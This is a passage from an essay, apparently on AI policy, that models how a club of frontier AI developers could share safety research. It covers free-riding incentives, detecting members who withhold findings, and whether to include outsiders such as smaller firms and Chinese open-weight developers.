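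Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six members each make one valuable finding a year. Sharing it gives each of the other five a benefit of 2 and costs the owner 3 in lost business. If everyone shares, each member gains

5 × 2 − 3 = 7

A member that secretly keeps its finding gains 10, compared with 7 if it shares. If the others find out, they expel it, and it loses the 7 it would have gained the following year. It therefore does better by keeping the finding unless the others have more than a 3/7 chance (about 43%) of discovering the deception. If the member expects to lose three years of benefits, the threshold falls to 1/7 (about 14%). A club that members expect to last is much better at discouraging free-riding, provided the club can detect free-riding at all.

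A member can hold back its best work and still contribute something every month, so withholding is difficult to detect. The others may find out years later, when that member publishes a paper or one of its researchers changes jobs. Auditors with confidential access to unpublished research could check sooner.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that might eventually do some of this. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they hope to launch it by early 2027, and that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies haven't set out its enforcement powers, and the reported plans don't include checks on whether members share their research.

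Members can also free-ride by doing less research. In the earlier illustration, with six developers instead of three, no lost sales (d = 0) and full sharing, each developer does 12/7, or about 1.7, units of research, compared with 6 under secrecy. Each still ends up with 10.3 units of knowledge instead of 6, so the club makes their models safer. A minimum contribution could raise the total further, but members would have to agree on how to measure research. Counting papers or reported jailbreaks would reward quantity over importance.

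### Developers outside the club

Requiring members to contribute discourages free-riding, but it also keeps out developers with little to offer, who may need the knowledge most. Suppose that six club members each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, and two outsiders each have a 3% chance. The combined risk is about 11.4%. A technique that halves a developer's risk lowers this to about 8.7% if only the six members use it or if only the two outsiders do. If all eight use it, the risk falls to 5.9%.

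Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and all startups and smaller developers are outside the Forum. Some of them may have good safety teams, but a small developer that can't afford a large team would benefit from the members' findings and have little to offer in return.

Outsiders may also distrust a group that their largest competitors control. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He asked who would write the rules and who could take part, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with those companies, but the concern is reasonable. If customers demanded membership as a sign of safety, the members could hurt a rival by refusing to admit it.

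One solution is to give outsiders some of the knowledge without requiring a contribution. Cybersecurity companies often publish general advice and keep the details of new attacks within smaller groups. The Forum could similarly publish general guidance on dangerous requests and give sensitive test data to any developer that could protect it. Members would lose little if the shared material made other models safer without making them much more capable.

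Chinese developers are harder to include. A group that works partly to stop them from copying its members' models is unlikely to admit them, and the risks covered by the proposed American exemption include theft by Chinese organisations. Yet several of these developers release open weights that people use worldwide. Unless governments arrange a separate exchange, these developers will get alignment techniques mainly from published work or their own research.
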